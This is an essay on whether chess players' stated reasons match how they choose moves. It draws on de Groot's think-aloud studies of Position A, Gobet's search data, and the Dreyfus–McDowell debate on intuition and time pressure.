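Aagaard's own example involved a bishop move, 19. Bf5, that he found after thinking for almost 50 minutes on the previous turn. Hendriks wondered what Aagaard would have said if no such move had existed. But Aagaard spent those 50 minutes before he knew whether there was a solution, which counts against the charge of hindsight. The time he spent shows that he thought the decision was important at the time, but not that he was right.

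Researchers have tried to measure qualities such as risk from the position itself. *Fragility of Chess positions* (2024) maps which pieces attack and defend which others, and identifies attacked pieces that connect much of this network. The fragility score picks out turning points in known games, but it does not directly measure how a person would cope with them.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, starts instead from the gap between the engine's best move and its second best. If the gap is Δ centipawns, the model gives a player a probability of

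p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

of finding the best move, where Δ₀ stands for the player's skill. Barthelemy set Δ₀ at 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. When the best move is better by 100 centipawns, the model's expert almost always finds it and the beginner does so 73 per cent of the time. When it is better by only 10, the expert finds it 73 per cent of the time and the beginner is close to guessing.

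Barthelemy measured a position's difficulty by adding up −log₂ p over eight half-moves of the engine's principal variation, where p is the probability that a player chooses each move. The score is 0 if every move is obvious and 8 if every choice is a coin toss, and he treated scores above 4 as hard. He scored about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. The beginner's average stayed above 6 throughout the game, while the expert's was often below 4. Experts had most difficulty in roughly level positions, and about 64 per cent of all the positions were within 100 centipawns of level.

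Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations are often of little practical use to human players. However, the beginners and experts in this study are settings in a formula, not real players. The measure also treats two nearly equal moves as a hard choice because it is hard to guess which one the engine will rank higher, but a player who picks the wrong one loses almost nothing. The score measures how hard it is to reproduce the engine's line, and a player can often keep an advantage without doing that.

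### What players do about risk

In the largest study, *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, Holdaway and Vul (2021) calculated the riskiness of moves in more than a billion online games. They found that players' willingness to take risks depends on the state of the game and on the opponent, and that the opponent affects experts and novices differently. These findings are consistent with players adjusting risk to circumstances, but they cannot show why anyone played a particular move.

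Chassy and Gobet (2020), in *Influence of Experts' Domain-specific Knowledge on Risk Taking in Adversarial Situations*, looked only at White's first move. They classed 1. e4 as risky and three other common first moves as conservative because results in earlier games varied more after 1. e4 (a standard deviation of 42.69 per cent against 41.59). In the 73,341 games studied, 54.4 per cent of players chose the risky move. Stronger players chose it less often, with 51.4 per cent of masters playing it against other masters and 56.7 per cent of amateurs playing it against other amateurs.

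The difference in risk between these first moves is tiny. In Chassy and Gobet's figures, 1. e4 also scored slightly worse, about 53 per cent against 54, so players who chose it took slightly more risk for no gain. Many players open with 1. e4 because they learned it as children or have prepared it at home, so their choice is poor evidence that they were weighing risks.

Carow and Witzig measured risk move by move. They trained a neural network on about two million games by strong players to predict how many centipawns a good human player would lose in a given position, and used the prediction as the position's difficulty. They call a move risky if the difficulty of the player's next decision varies a lot with the opponent's reply. They then compared about 162,000 half-moves from six World Cups, where tied players continue with less and less time.

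Time pressure made the players slightly more cautious. One minute less on the clock reduced the measured risk of a move by about 0.12 per cent. The effect was especially clear in games that a player had to win to stay in the tournament, which is odd because safe play is least useful in those games. Players also tended to take more risks after a mistake or in a bad position, although this is only a correlation.

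One of their examples, a 2021 World Cup game between Brkic and Barrientos, shows how much such a measure can explain. White had just pushed a pawn to a6, towards Black's king. Stockfish's best answer was 21…f4, an attack on White's king. Barrientos played 21…b6, the engine's fifth choice, which was 115 centipawns worse. Across White's five best replies, the variance in difficulty was 445 after 21…f4 but only 23 after 21…b6. The move 21…b6 therefore had an advantage for Black, whose next decision would be about equally hard whichever of these replies White chose.

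Barrientos could have played 21…b6 because he disliked uncertainty, because he never thought of attacking the other king, or because a miscalculation made 21…f4 seem to lose by force, and the figures would be the same in each case.

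## Calculated lines as reasons

A calculated line is the easiest of a player's reasons to check, because it names the moves and replies the player is relying on. If a player says "I take, you take back, and then I win a piece", one overlooked reply is enough to prove the claim wrong. Disagreements about how much danger a king was in are harder to settle.

### One reply can refute a line

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot analysed a position from one of his own tournament games in which the choice of move depends on such a reply. He called it Position A. White has a king on g1, a queen on d3, rooks on c1 and f1, bishops on a2 and g5, knights on c3 and e5, and pawns on a3, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b6, rooks on c8 and f8, bishops on c6 and e7, knights on d5 and f6, and pawns on a7, b7, e6, f7, g6 and h7. It is White's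 turn.

White can capture Black's knight on d5 with either a knight or a bishop. If the knight captures first, play continues 1. Nxd5 Nxd5 2. Bxd5. White now threatens the bishop on e7, which has lost its only defender, but Black moves next and takes White's other bishop with 2…Bxg5. If the bishop captures first, play continues 1. Bxd5 Nxd5 2. Nxd5. White's knight now attacks Black's queen, so 2…Bxg5 would lose the queen. If Black takes the knight instead, White takes the bishop on e7 and is a piece ahead. A player who says "I took on d5 because it wins a piece" is therefore right only if the bishop captured first.

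Even grandmasters give lines that fail this kind of check. Salo Flohr, one of the strongest players of the 1930s, chose 1. Nxc6 in Position A, partly because of a line that ended with a white knight landing on d7. He was thinking of the knight from e5, but it had captured on c6 at the start of the line and Black had already taken it. De Groot reports that Flohr noticed the mistake later and probably hoped nobody else would.

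The move itself was quite good. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) rates it second best, with a solid advantage for White. Flohr had also mentioned the two bishops and Black's weak pawns, which were sound justifications. The impossible line did not justify the move, but it may still have been part of why he played it.

It takes much more work to prove a line right than to prove it wrong. White needs only one good move at each turn, but must have an answer to everything Black might do. If Black has 30 legal moves each time, a complete proof that White wins in three moves covers 30 × 30 = 900 lines, but an opponent can disprove it by finding one that fails. In practice, players dismiss most replies in groups. If White is attacking the queen, for example, nearly all the replies that ignore the attack fail for the same reason.

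To show that a move is best, a player must also show that the alternatives are worse. De Groot describes a proof in two parts, using rough scores such as 10 for a won position, 7 for a favourable one and 5 for an even one. The positive part shows that the chosen move gives White at least, for example, 8 against any reply. The negative part shows that after every other White move, Black has a reply that holds White to 6 or less. Published notes often give a few lines from the positive part and omit the negative part. Shahade's note on 23…Na4, for instance, gave one line after one White reply.

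### Every line ends in a judgement

Few calculated lines reach checkmate. Players usually stop when they can judge the position without calculating further, ideally at what de Groot calls a dead position, where no captures or other immediate tactics remain. If they stop earlier, with pieces still under attack, their judgement is less certain.

After 1. Bxd5 in Position A, Black's best reply is to take back with the pawn, 1…exd5, which loses nothing immediately. One of de Groot's experts, a strong Amsterdam club player, considered this line and continued it with 2. Qf3, attacking the knight on f6. He saw that Black could defend with 2…Qd8, thought it a pity to give up a good bishop for nothing, and eventually played a different first move. Max Euwe, world champion from 1935 to 1937, also got as far as 2. Qf3. The only defence he named was 2…Kg7, which he thought looked very unpleasant for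 Black, and he played 1. Bxd5.

Euwe was right. According to de Groot's analysis, White wins even after 2…Qd8 by bringing a rook to e1 and keeping the knight on f6 tied down. The expert had looked as far ahead on this branch as Euwe, a former world champion, and had found a defence that Euwe did not mention, but he misjudged the resulting position. An opponent checking both lines would have found no illegal or obviously wrong moves.

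The judgement at the end of a line can be very brief. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play*, compared chess programs with de Groot's transcripts and with a transcript they had recorded themselves, also on Position A. De Groot's players often ended a line by naming a single advantage, such as an open file, or by calling the position won without saying why. They seldom added up points for and against. A player who gives a line therefore makes part of their reasoning very precise, but the final judgement may be as vague as "I stood better".

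### How de Groot recorded players' thinking

De Groot collected his transcripts between 1938 and 1943, while he was a psychology student and an active international player. His participants included six grandmasters, among them Euwe and the reigning world champion Alexander Alekhine, four masters, two Dutch women's champions and ten weaker players. De Groot occasionally took part himself. He held sessions with several of the grandmasters while they were in the Netherlands for a tournament, and ran other sessions on the ships that took players to and from Buenos Aires in 1939. Nineteen people worked on Position A.

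The experimenter set up an unfamiliar position on an ordinary board, sat down opposite the player, and asked them to choose a move as if the position had arisen in one of their own tournament games. He told the player to say everything they thought, including attempts that failed, and if they fell silent too long, he asked what they were thinking. The session ended only when the player moved a piece, because many players announced a move and then went on thinking.

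De Groot had no tape recorder and wrote down the players' words by hand, so the transcripts are probably incomplete. They also leave out anything a player saw but did not say. But the players spoke before they had chosen a move, so they could not yet fit their reasons to a decision. This does not settle whether such reports can be trusted.

He divided the longer transcripts into four phases. In orientation, the player takes in the position, counts the pieces and notices threats and general plans. In exploration, the player tries out a few moves and follows each a short way. In investigation, the player follows more lines and follows them more deeply. In the last phase, proof, the player checks and sums up the results until they make a convincing case for one move.

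Players kept returning to the same candidate move during these phases, and each time they tended to look further ahead or consider more replies. De Groot called this progressive deepening. The Dutch master Nico Cortlever, playing Black in an endgame, considered seven different first moves 14 times in all over 15 minutes. Five of those times he was looking at 1…Rb8, the move he finally chose. He first put it aside because 2. Re7 looked annoying. He soon noticed that he could answer by taking the pawn on b2, so he returned to 1…Rb8 and considered White's other replies. Later he found a way to combine the move with an attack on White's king.

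De Groot's explanation for why players return to rejected moves is that they come to want more evidence before dropping a move. Early on, one discouraging line is enough, because the player only wants a general idea of what is possible. Later the player wants to be more certain and examines the rejected moves more thoroughly. Players also change their goals. Someone who hopes to win material may reject several decent moves, find that nothing wins material, and then return to the best of them with a more modest goal.

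The lines players calculated were real reasons for their moves, but they were often not enough to settle the choice. Even at the end, a player's argument usually had gaps. De Groot found that players filled these with a feeling or a hunch, and sometimes with a plain preference for one move.

### Euwe's fifteen minutes

Euwe worked on Position A for 15 minutes in December 1938. He first noted that White's pawn on d4 was isolated, with no neighbouring pawns to protect it, but that White's pieces had more freedom. He saw that Black threatened to take the pawn on b2 with the queen, and decided that this mattered because White's bishop on a2 had no defender. He also noticed that Black's knights on d5 and f6 were tied down.

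He then tried several moves quickly. Taking on d5 or c6 with a knight led to nothing clear. He looked at 1. Bh6 but couldn't see how to follow it up. Pushing the b-pawn to b4 would meet Black's threat. He thought at first that it ran into trouble after an exchange on c3, but then realised his queen could recapture there. He described all this as rather disorderly.

To be more systematic, he listed the captures: 1. Nxc6, 1. Nxd5, "maybe" 1. Bxd5, and 1. Bxf6. He had not mentioned the winning move before, and he did not start with it.

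He checked 1. Nxc6 first. In one line it seemed to win a pawn, but then he found a better recapture for Black and saw no immediate gain. He kept the move as an option because it would at least give him the two bishops.

He next considered 1. Nxd5. After 1…Nxd5 2. Bxd5 Bxg5 he looked for something better and tried 3. Rxc6, which left too many pieces hanging. He also tried exchanging the other bishop on move 2, but Black recaptured. He returned to the main line, tried 3. Bxc6, saw that Black could take his rook on c1, and concluded that he could gain nothing from it.

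Then he asked whether 1. Bxd5 would make any difference. He first assumed that 1…Nxd5 would lead to the same difficulties as before, but almost at once he saw that 2. Nxd5 now wins a piece, and he changed his verdict on 1. Bxd5.

Euwe went back to Black's other captures. If Black's bishop took on d5, the line 2. Bxf6 Bxf6 3. Nd7 Qd8 4. Nxd5 would win the exchange (a rook for a knight or bishop). He found no forced win after the remaining capture, 1…exd5, but he judged Black's knight on f6 weak, the bishop on e7 loose and the bishop on c6 badly placed. He admitted that much was still undecided, and played 1. Bxd5.

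De Groot says that Euwe discovered the strength of 1. Bxd5 by chance while calculating. Alekhine picked it out as the first move worth considering, ruled out two of Black's recaptures, and spent much of his remaining time checking that nothing else was better. Calculation changed Euwe's opinion of the move and mostly confirmed Alekhine's, but both could have given the same three lines as their reason for it.

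### Kotov's tree and the published note

In *Think Like a Grandmaster*, Kotov advised players to list all the candidate moves before analysing any of them, to follow each branch of the resulting tree only once, and then to compare the final positions. *Kotov Syndrome*, an article on his method, explains that he wanted to prevent a common failure, in which a player calculates without a system and ends up blundering badly.

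This is advice about how to think, so de Groot's transcripts cannot refute it by showing that grandmasters did something else. But many strong players consider it unrealistic. *The Candidate Moves Technique* says that no grandmaster calculates so strictly, though it recommends listing candidates to find ideas. Lichess' *Candidate Moves* notes that the English grandmaster John Nunn also criticised the rule of examining each branch only once.

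Euwe's session is not clear evidence against Kotov's rules, because he had listed 1. Bxd5 before he began his serious analysis, and a player who followed the rules could have reached it in turn. Reuben Fine, an American grandmaster, is a better counterexample. After about six minutes, he had considered several other moves and was analysing a line that began with 1. Rfe1, in which Black took the pawn on b2 and White replied with Bxd5. The line was poor, because White had a knight move that would have won a piece. But it made Fine consider playing Bxd5 immediately, and he soon saw that this was best. If he had settled his list of candidates at the start and kept to it, he would have missed the move.

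Gobet's data suggest that stronger players jump between moves less, as Kotov advised, but still look at some moves more than once. Gobet gave Position A to 48 Swiss players and counted how often they returned to a move. Masters returned to a move after looking at a different one only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.7 times for players two levels below them. But masters more often started again on the move they had just been analysing, 4.9 times against 2.4. Both differences were statistically reliable when Gobet looked only at the move each player had revisited most.

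A published note on 1. Bxd5 would explain why the move is good, but not how anybody found it. De Groot's own analysis of the position, for example, goes through Black's three recaptures and gives White's answer to each. It is clearer than any of the transcripts and better chess, but it leaves out Euwe's failed attempts with 1. Nxd5, which had shown him why the order of captures mattered, and the bad line that led Fine to the move.

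Lodewijk Prins, a Dutch master, gave two accounts of 1. Bxd5, one while choosing his move and one afterwards. He was the first player tested, and de Groot's instructions allowed him to fill in his thinking after he had moved. While choosing, he named 1. Bxd5 as a possibility without saying what had led him to it. Afterwards he gave a neat argument: taking with the knight first fails to Black's capture on g5, so the knight should wait until the second move and the bishop must take first. He may have thought this at the time without saying it, or worked it out later.

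### How far ahead strong players look

De Groot found that masters calculated no deeper than weaker players, contrary to his expectation. On Position A, four of the five grandmasters he compared played 1. Bxd5 and none of the five experts did, yet the two groups looked about equally far ahead and considered similar numbers of positions. He concluded that grandmasters see more quickly what a position is about and calculate more relevant lines. Many of the weaker players never mentioned 1. Bxd5, apparently because they did not think of exchanging a strong attacking bishop for a knight.

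Critics pointed out that five players in each group were too few to reveal a modest difference, and that the experts were themselves strong players. Gobet's Swiss sample was larger and had a wider range of strength, with 12 players at each of four levels. Those at the lowest level, class B, were ordinary club players. The table compares his averages with de Groot's, with depth in half-moves.

| Position A | De Groot: grandmasters | De Groot: experts | Gobet: masters | Gobet: experts | Gobet: class A | Gobet: class B |
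|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Positions considered | 35.0 | 30.8 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Positions per minute | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Average depth | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Greatest depth | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Different first moves | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Gobet found that stronger players looked further ahead on average, by about 0.6 of a half-move for every 200 rating points. The differences in greatest depth and in the number of positions they considered were not statistically significant. Rating explained more of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves than search did. It accounted for 29.2 per cent of that variation, and still for 17.6 per cent after Gobet allowed for how deeply and widely each player had searched.

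Campitelli and Gobet (2004) disagreed with de Groot much more sharply. They gave players complex positions and found that stronger players searched much deeper and faster and considered many more positions. For strong masters, some of these measures were ten times higher than in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that previous research had vastly underestimated how much experts can calculate.

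Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, thought their results as a whole supported de Groot's view that recognising familiar patterns matters more than search, with one correction about search speed. They asked 22 players, from class A to grandmaster, to think aloud about two positions. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the others, and both groups were substantially faster than players in earlier studies.

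Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of positions. Gobet points out that a player with enough knowledge can see that White is winning in Position A without looking more than nine half-moves ahead. A strong player doesn't need to look further, so the position cannot show how far that player could look. Campitelli and Gobet chose positions that demanded more calculation, and their players calculated more. De Groot was right that deeper search did not explain his grandmasters' better moves in Position A, but his results don't show that depth is unimportant elsewhere.

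A longer line is not necessarily a better reason. The deepest line in Gobet's study, at 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player did not know when to stop, because he could not judge the positions along the way and had to continue until he reached a very simple endgame. A master might have stopped much earlier and said only that White was better. An opponent would then have fewer moves to check, but more of the argument would depend on the master's judgement.

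## Whether fast, intuitive moves rest on reasons

De Groot's players thought aloud for several minutes before they moved. In a fast game a player may have only a few seconds, and there may be no such thinking to record. Players still explain these moves afterwards. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that such explanations describe nothing that happened when the player moved. He developed the argument with his brother Stuart, an operations researcher who had captained Harvard's chess team.

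### Dreyfus's argument

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus divide learning a skill into five stages. A novice at chess learns what each piece is worth and follows rules, such as exchanging pieces whenever the opponent loses more. An advanced beginner starts to recognise features that have no exact definition, such as a weakened king's side. A competent player chooses a plan and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. A proficient player, at master level, immediately sees what to aim for but has to calculate how to achieve it. Experts, meaning international masters and grandmasters, immediately see both what to aim for and which move to make.

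The argument about reasons then has four steps:

1. Experts often find a good move almost at once.
2. At that speed they cannot deliberate, because they have no time to compare alternatives.
3. The move is therefore a direct response to the position, and the player did not make it for a reason.
4. Any reasons the player gives later describe nothing that went on at the time.

For the first two steps, Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, relies on the claim that excellent players can take five to ten seconds a move, or less, without playing seriously worse. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, gives a more extreme case, recalling a grandmaster who said that in desperate time trouble his arm sometimes went out and made a move before he could take in the position. Dreyfus compares this to the way a person's hand adjusts to the shape of a door handle as they leave a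 room. The situation prompts the response, and the person doesn't have to notice the handle as a handle.

The fourth step rests on the brothers' claim that experts who are asked for their rules go back to the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. A ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets may know from that experience which gun fired a particular one. In court, the expert has to talk about individual marks on the metal instead, and the brothers think this testimony is no longer expert.

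The Dreyfus brothers sometimes put the view very strongly, writing that the expert normally "does not even think". But they also say that the best experts think before acting when they have time. When Gobet accused the brothers of denying that experts search at all, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this a caricature in their *Commentary* on an article of his. The brothers say that a master may examine a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. Stuart Dreyfus had nevertheless argued in 1982 that such calculation is not crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. So the brothers can accept that Euwe really deliberated for 15 minutes over Position A, because their argument concerns the moves that players make without such deliberation.

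### Whether players can think at that speed

Stuart Dreyfus tested the second step informally with the international master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own. The brothers concluded that Kaplan could play fluent, coordinated chess with his analytical mind completely occupied.

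The games suggest that a very strong player can find good moves without giving chess full attention. It is unclear how much the adding weakened Kaplan's play. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, complain that the brothers don't say how far apart the two players were in strength, how Kaplan played without the numbers, or whether the set-up disturbed his opponent too. Suppose Kaplan was 200 rating points stronger. He would normally have scored about 76 per cent. A score of 55 per cent would still count as more than holding his own, but it would mean that the adding had lowered his playing strength by about 165 points. He may also have looked ahead a little between numbers.

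In controlled experiments with many more players, Robbins and colleagues (1995) found that players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. The positions were tactical, so a defender of the brothers could say that Kaplan had won by strategy instead. Gobet and Chassy find that unlikely because almost every master game has moments when short-term calculation matters.

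In *How Fast Can You Think?*, the philosopher Barbara Montero describes having four strong players think aloud during online games with one minute a side for the whole game. All four expected talking to slow them down too much, but they talked almost without a break. One wondered about moving a pawn to b6, considered the reply f3, turned to c5 and d5, and then worried about reaching a type of position they didn't want. The players beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones, and felt they had played at least as well as usual.

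In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero (2019) draws on two small studies and players' own reports to argue that one-minute games involve conscious deliberation. This counts against Dreyfus's view that experts fall back to competence when they attend to what they are doing. However, the trial in which players spoke as they played was very small and had no silent games for comparison. Montero notes that speaking may have made the players conscious of thoughts they would otherwise have missed, and she calls for larger studies.

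Players in one-minute games also have more than a minute to think, because they can think during the opponent's turns. If both use their full minute in a 40-move game, each has about three seconds between one move and the next, which may be enough to prepare a reply. C. D. A. Evans, an expert at such games who has written with Montero, suggests that Dreyfus's grandmaster may have been carrying out a move he had already planned, or using a figure of speech.

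So players can do some conscious thinking even in one-minute games. Nobody has shown that they do it before every move.

### Chunks and templates

A few seconds of thought would not help a beginner much, so something else must explain why experts' fast moves are good. Dreyfus thought that experts respond to the position as a whole that nobody can break down into parts. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) proposed instead that experts recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A chunk might be a castled king and the pawns in front of it.

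*Expert Intuition under Time Pressure* (Burns, 2025) recounts how Chase and Simon tested a master, an advanced player and a beginner. The players copied one position while looking back at it as often as they liked, and rebuilt others from memory after seeing them for five seconds. Chase and Simon counted pieces as one chunk if the player placed them within two seconds of each other. The master remembered more chunks, and larger ones.

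In Simon's theory, players learn to connect chunks with moves. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns around the enemy king brings to mind a bishop sacrifice that often works against it. The player once had to find the sacrifice by slow thinking, but now recalls it immediately.

The Dreyfus brothers objected that a position contains several chunks, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player chooses among them. Other critics thought a chunk of a few pieces was too small to suggest a good move. Gobet and Simon responded by proposing templates, which are larger patterns that develop from chunks a player meets often and leave room for details that vary from game to game.

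Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* describes a computer model called SEARCH that combines these patterns with calculation. The model recognises patterns both on the board and in each position it looks ahead to. A familiar pattern can lengthen the search by providing the next move, or end it by providing an evaluation. When the model had 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster, templates generated 62 per cent of the moves in its search, chunks 23 per cent and general rules of thumb 15 per cent. The model shows that recognition and search can work together in this way, but the percentages for human grandmasters may differ.

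Experiments confirm that strong players understand a lot very quickly. Campitelli and Gobet found that a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players, from candidate masters to the world's best, judged positions that they had to understand as a whole. Differences in skill accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their errors. The study presents this as support for holistic intuition, but a player with a large store of templates should also judge whole positions well, so the result doesn't favour Dreyfus over Gobet.

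### What less time costs

If strong players choose moves mainly by recognizing patterns, having less time to think should make their play only slightly worse, whereas it should make their play much worse if they rely mainly on calculation. Researchers have compared fast and slow games by top players to test this, but they disagree about how big a decline counts as large.

Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, faced four to eight members of a national team simultaneously. He had far less time per move than usual, and his performance fell from a rating of about 2750 to 2646. Gobet and Simon called the loss small. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, called it significant, because it would have dropped the world's top player to about number 60. A 104-point advantage is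 a clear edge, but the weaker player still scores about 35 per cent of the points.

Gobet later added four more matches and reported a median performance of 2682. The size of the loss varied a lot between matches, with the middle half of the results spanning about 200 points. Montero also cites work by Chang and Lane (2016) suggesting that simultaneous exhibitions leave time to calculate. If so, Kasparov's results do not measure recognition alone.

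Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared games between the same top grandmasters under three conditions. They used an engine to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid blindfold (without sight of the board) | under 30 seconds or so | 7.63 |

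Chabris and Hearst considered the increase in blunders from slow to rapid games substantial, and took it as evidence against the view that recognition matters more than search. Gobet took the same figures as evidence for that view, because the players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5 per cent more blunders. A grandmaster who makes 40 moves a game would go from one blunder every five games to one every three or four.

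Gobet admits that nobody can say whether this is a lot. Neither theory predicted a figure, and Chabris and Hearst gave no blunder rates for weaker players to compare it with. His own reading also assumes that losing five-sixths of the thinking time should badly hurt a player who relies on search, which isn't obvious. If a player considers three moves at every turn, examining six times as many positions takes the search less than two half-moves deeper, and that extra depth may seldom change the choice. But blunder counts include only gross errors, and top players often lose by accumulating small ones, so hurrying could harm their play more than the table suggests.

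Other comparisons have similar problems. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results at about five seconds a move share 81 per cent of their variance with ratings from slow chess. The best slow players are therefore usually the best fast players, but that could be because they recognise more or because they calculate faster. A 2025 thesis by another Burns compared 200 games from a one-minute championship with 200 from a championship at 15 minutes a side, and found more accurate play in the longer games. He had reasoned that there should be no difference if intuition defines expertise. That test is too strict, since players could rely mainly on recognition and still use extra time to catch mistakes.

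Experts play well at speed, though they play better with more time. So the first step of Dreyfus's argument is roughly right, and the second is at least sometimes right. The third is a philosophical claim, and counting blunders can't test it.

### Reasons without deliberation

The philosopher John McDowell rejects the third step, though he agrees that skilled people often act without deliberating first. *McDowell on action and intention #2* (2017), a blog post on his view, notes that he accepts that intentional actions can be direct responses to the surroundings, but follows Anscombe in treating practical reasoning as very important. For McDowell, people use their understanding in the response itself. A chess master absorbed in a game knows what he is doing and can say why he made a move, even if he did not reason beforehand.

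Anscombe made a related point about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, which presents an action as the conclusion of a series of steps. A commenter on Montero's article quotes Anscombe as saying that the account would be absurd as a description of what goes through people's minds. In her view, it describes an order that is present whenever people act intentionally. "I want the queen, this check wins it, so I give the check" might be correct in that sense even if the player never thought it.

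Dreyfus replied that a capacity isn't always operating, so a player who can give reasons when asked may not have been using that ability during the move. He cited Jean-Paul Sartre's description of running after a streetcar, in which the runner is aware only of the streetcar to be caught. The "I" who was trying to catch it appears when he remembers the chase. Dreyfus thought that experts start monitoring themselves only when the brain signals that something is going wrong.

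Dreyfus is right to ask for more than a player's ability to give a reason afterwards. Ben, who played Nf7+ out of habit, could also explain later that it won the queen. But suppose Anna has practised so many forks that she now plays Nf7+ in half a second, as fast as Ben and with as little thought. If the queen were on b8 instead, Anna would look for another move, while Ben would give the same check. Neither deliberates in either position, yet Anna's choice depends on whether the knight wins the queen. When she gives that as her reason, she says something true about how she came to play the move.

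Dreyfus could accept this, because he thinks experts distinguish very finely between positions. He would deny that Anna's response involved any thought about queens, and might refuse to call the fork her reason. But then he can't say that her explanation describes nothing that happened. He has a better case when a move depends on small differences between thousands of remembered positions. The player can't put most of those differences into words, so a stated reason may be accurate and still leave out nearly everything that made the move seem right.

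O'Connor raises a different worry in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*. If nobody can reconstruct the reasons for an expert's absorbed actions, nobody can sensibly ask whether the expert acted for the wrong ones. O'Connor is concerned with how people free themselves from bad reasons, but the difficulty also arises in chess. If Clara plays Nf7+ instantly because she mistakenly thinks it is checkmate, her coach will want to find that out, since the same misjudgement could make her lose her next game.

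Montero and Evans (2011) defend a stronger view than McDowell's. They argue that even the intuitive side of chess is conceptual, and that it is rational because players can justify their moves. Strong players do remember rules they could cite, such as one that Kaplan taught the international master Larry Evans in the 1970s and that Evans never forgot. But players can remember a rule without using it, and Ben can also justify Nf7+, even though he played it out of habit.

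In his reply, *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), Gobet argues that Dreyfus's view and the one he is replying to are both too extreme. He says that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, that perception guides both, and that the philosophers on each side ignore emotion. His account of how experts play fits the evidence better than either alternative. But it doesn't settle the disagreement between Dreyfus and McDowell, because we can know which pattern brought a move to mind without knowing whether that pattern was the player's reason for making it.

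### Asking an expert "why?"

If Dreyfus is right, the most accurate explanation a player can give for a fast move is something like "it looked right". Any more detailed answer is a new analysis made after the move, and we would learn more by watching what the player does in similar positions. On McDowell's view, a player can truthfully say "to win the queen" even when they had no such thought at the time.

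Montero is closer to Dreyfus here than her criticism of him suggests. In the discussion below her article, she says that acting on autopilot means acting without a reason. A reader objects that a driver who turns right without thinking can still have turned because that was the way home. Montero answers that such a stock reply is good enough only for actions that nobody would question. So she and Dreyfus both tie having a reason to conscious thought, but disagree about how often experts think consciously. On her view, it is worth asking players for their conscious thoughts, preferably during the game.

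Gobet's account suggests asking what made the player think of the move and how they checked it. Players can probably answer the second question better, because they can remember a line they worked through but cannot observe which stored pattern brought the move to mind.

The two kinds of answer can be hard to separate. *It's intuition first, then calculation*, a post on a Chess.com forum, quotes grandmaster Aleksandr Beliavsky's story about the former world champion Mikhail Tal, who used to recite many variations after his games. Another grandmaster joked that Tal had thought them up after the game to support evaluations he really had made at the board. If the joke was accurate, an opponent who asked Tal for his reasons would have heard a true report of his judgement, supported by calculations he had not made during the game.

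## Post-hoc rationalisation by strong players

If Tal did make up variations after his games, he may not have known he was doing it. He could have been putting on a show for his opponents, but he could also have found the variations after winning and come to remember them as part of the game. Or he could have believed at the board that he was calculating when he was mostly judging.

Players can lie about why they chose a move, or in hindsight read the result or later analysis back into the decision. They can also be sincerely wrong about their own thinking, even while they are still doing it.

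Researchers can guard against lying and hindsight fairly easily. Players have less reason to lie to a psychologist in a laboratory than to a future opponent in a post-mortem, and if they describe their thinking before they move, they don't yet know how the game will end. They can still be sincerely wrong about their own thinking, and to detect this researchers need evidence other than the players' own accounts.

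### Notes that follow the result

The chess historian Edward Winter counts "annotating by result" among the worst traps for a chess writer, because it makes the winner seem to have played perfectly and the loser seem doomed from the start. One of his examples comes from *Agonía de un Genio*, Pablo Morán's book about Alekhine. Alekhine had White against Gallego at Gijón in 1944, and the game began with the Spanish Opening, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black drove the bishop back to a4 with the a-pawn and brought the other knight to f6, and White castled. Black then pushed the b-pawn to b5, which sent the bishop to b3, and developed a bishop to e7. White replied 7. d4.

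The book gives 7. d4 an exclamation mark, explaining that Black has departed from the usual move order, so White can push the pawn without first playing Re1. A year later, Alekhine reached the same position with Black against Medina at Sabadell. This time the book criticises 7. d4 and recommends 7. a4.

The two notes can't both be right, because they describe the same position. The results of the games don't fully explain the difference, since Alekhine beat Gallego but only drew with Medina. The notes seem to favour Alekhine, whichever side he had. Winter found the same contradiction in the English edition of 1989. Someone who read only the Gallego game would have had no reason to doubt the note, because the point about move order sounds like a good explanation. Hendriks made a similar complaint about textbook authors who pick out features to suit a move they already know is best.

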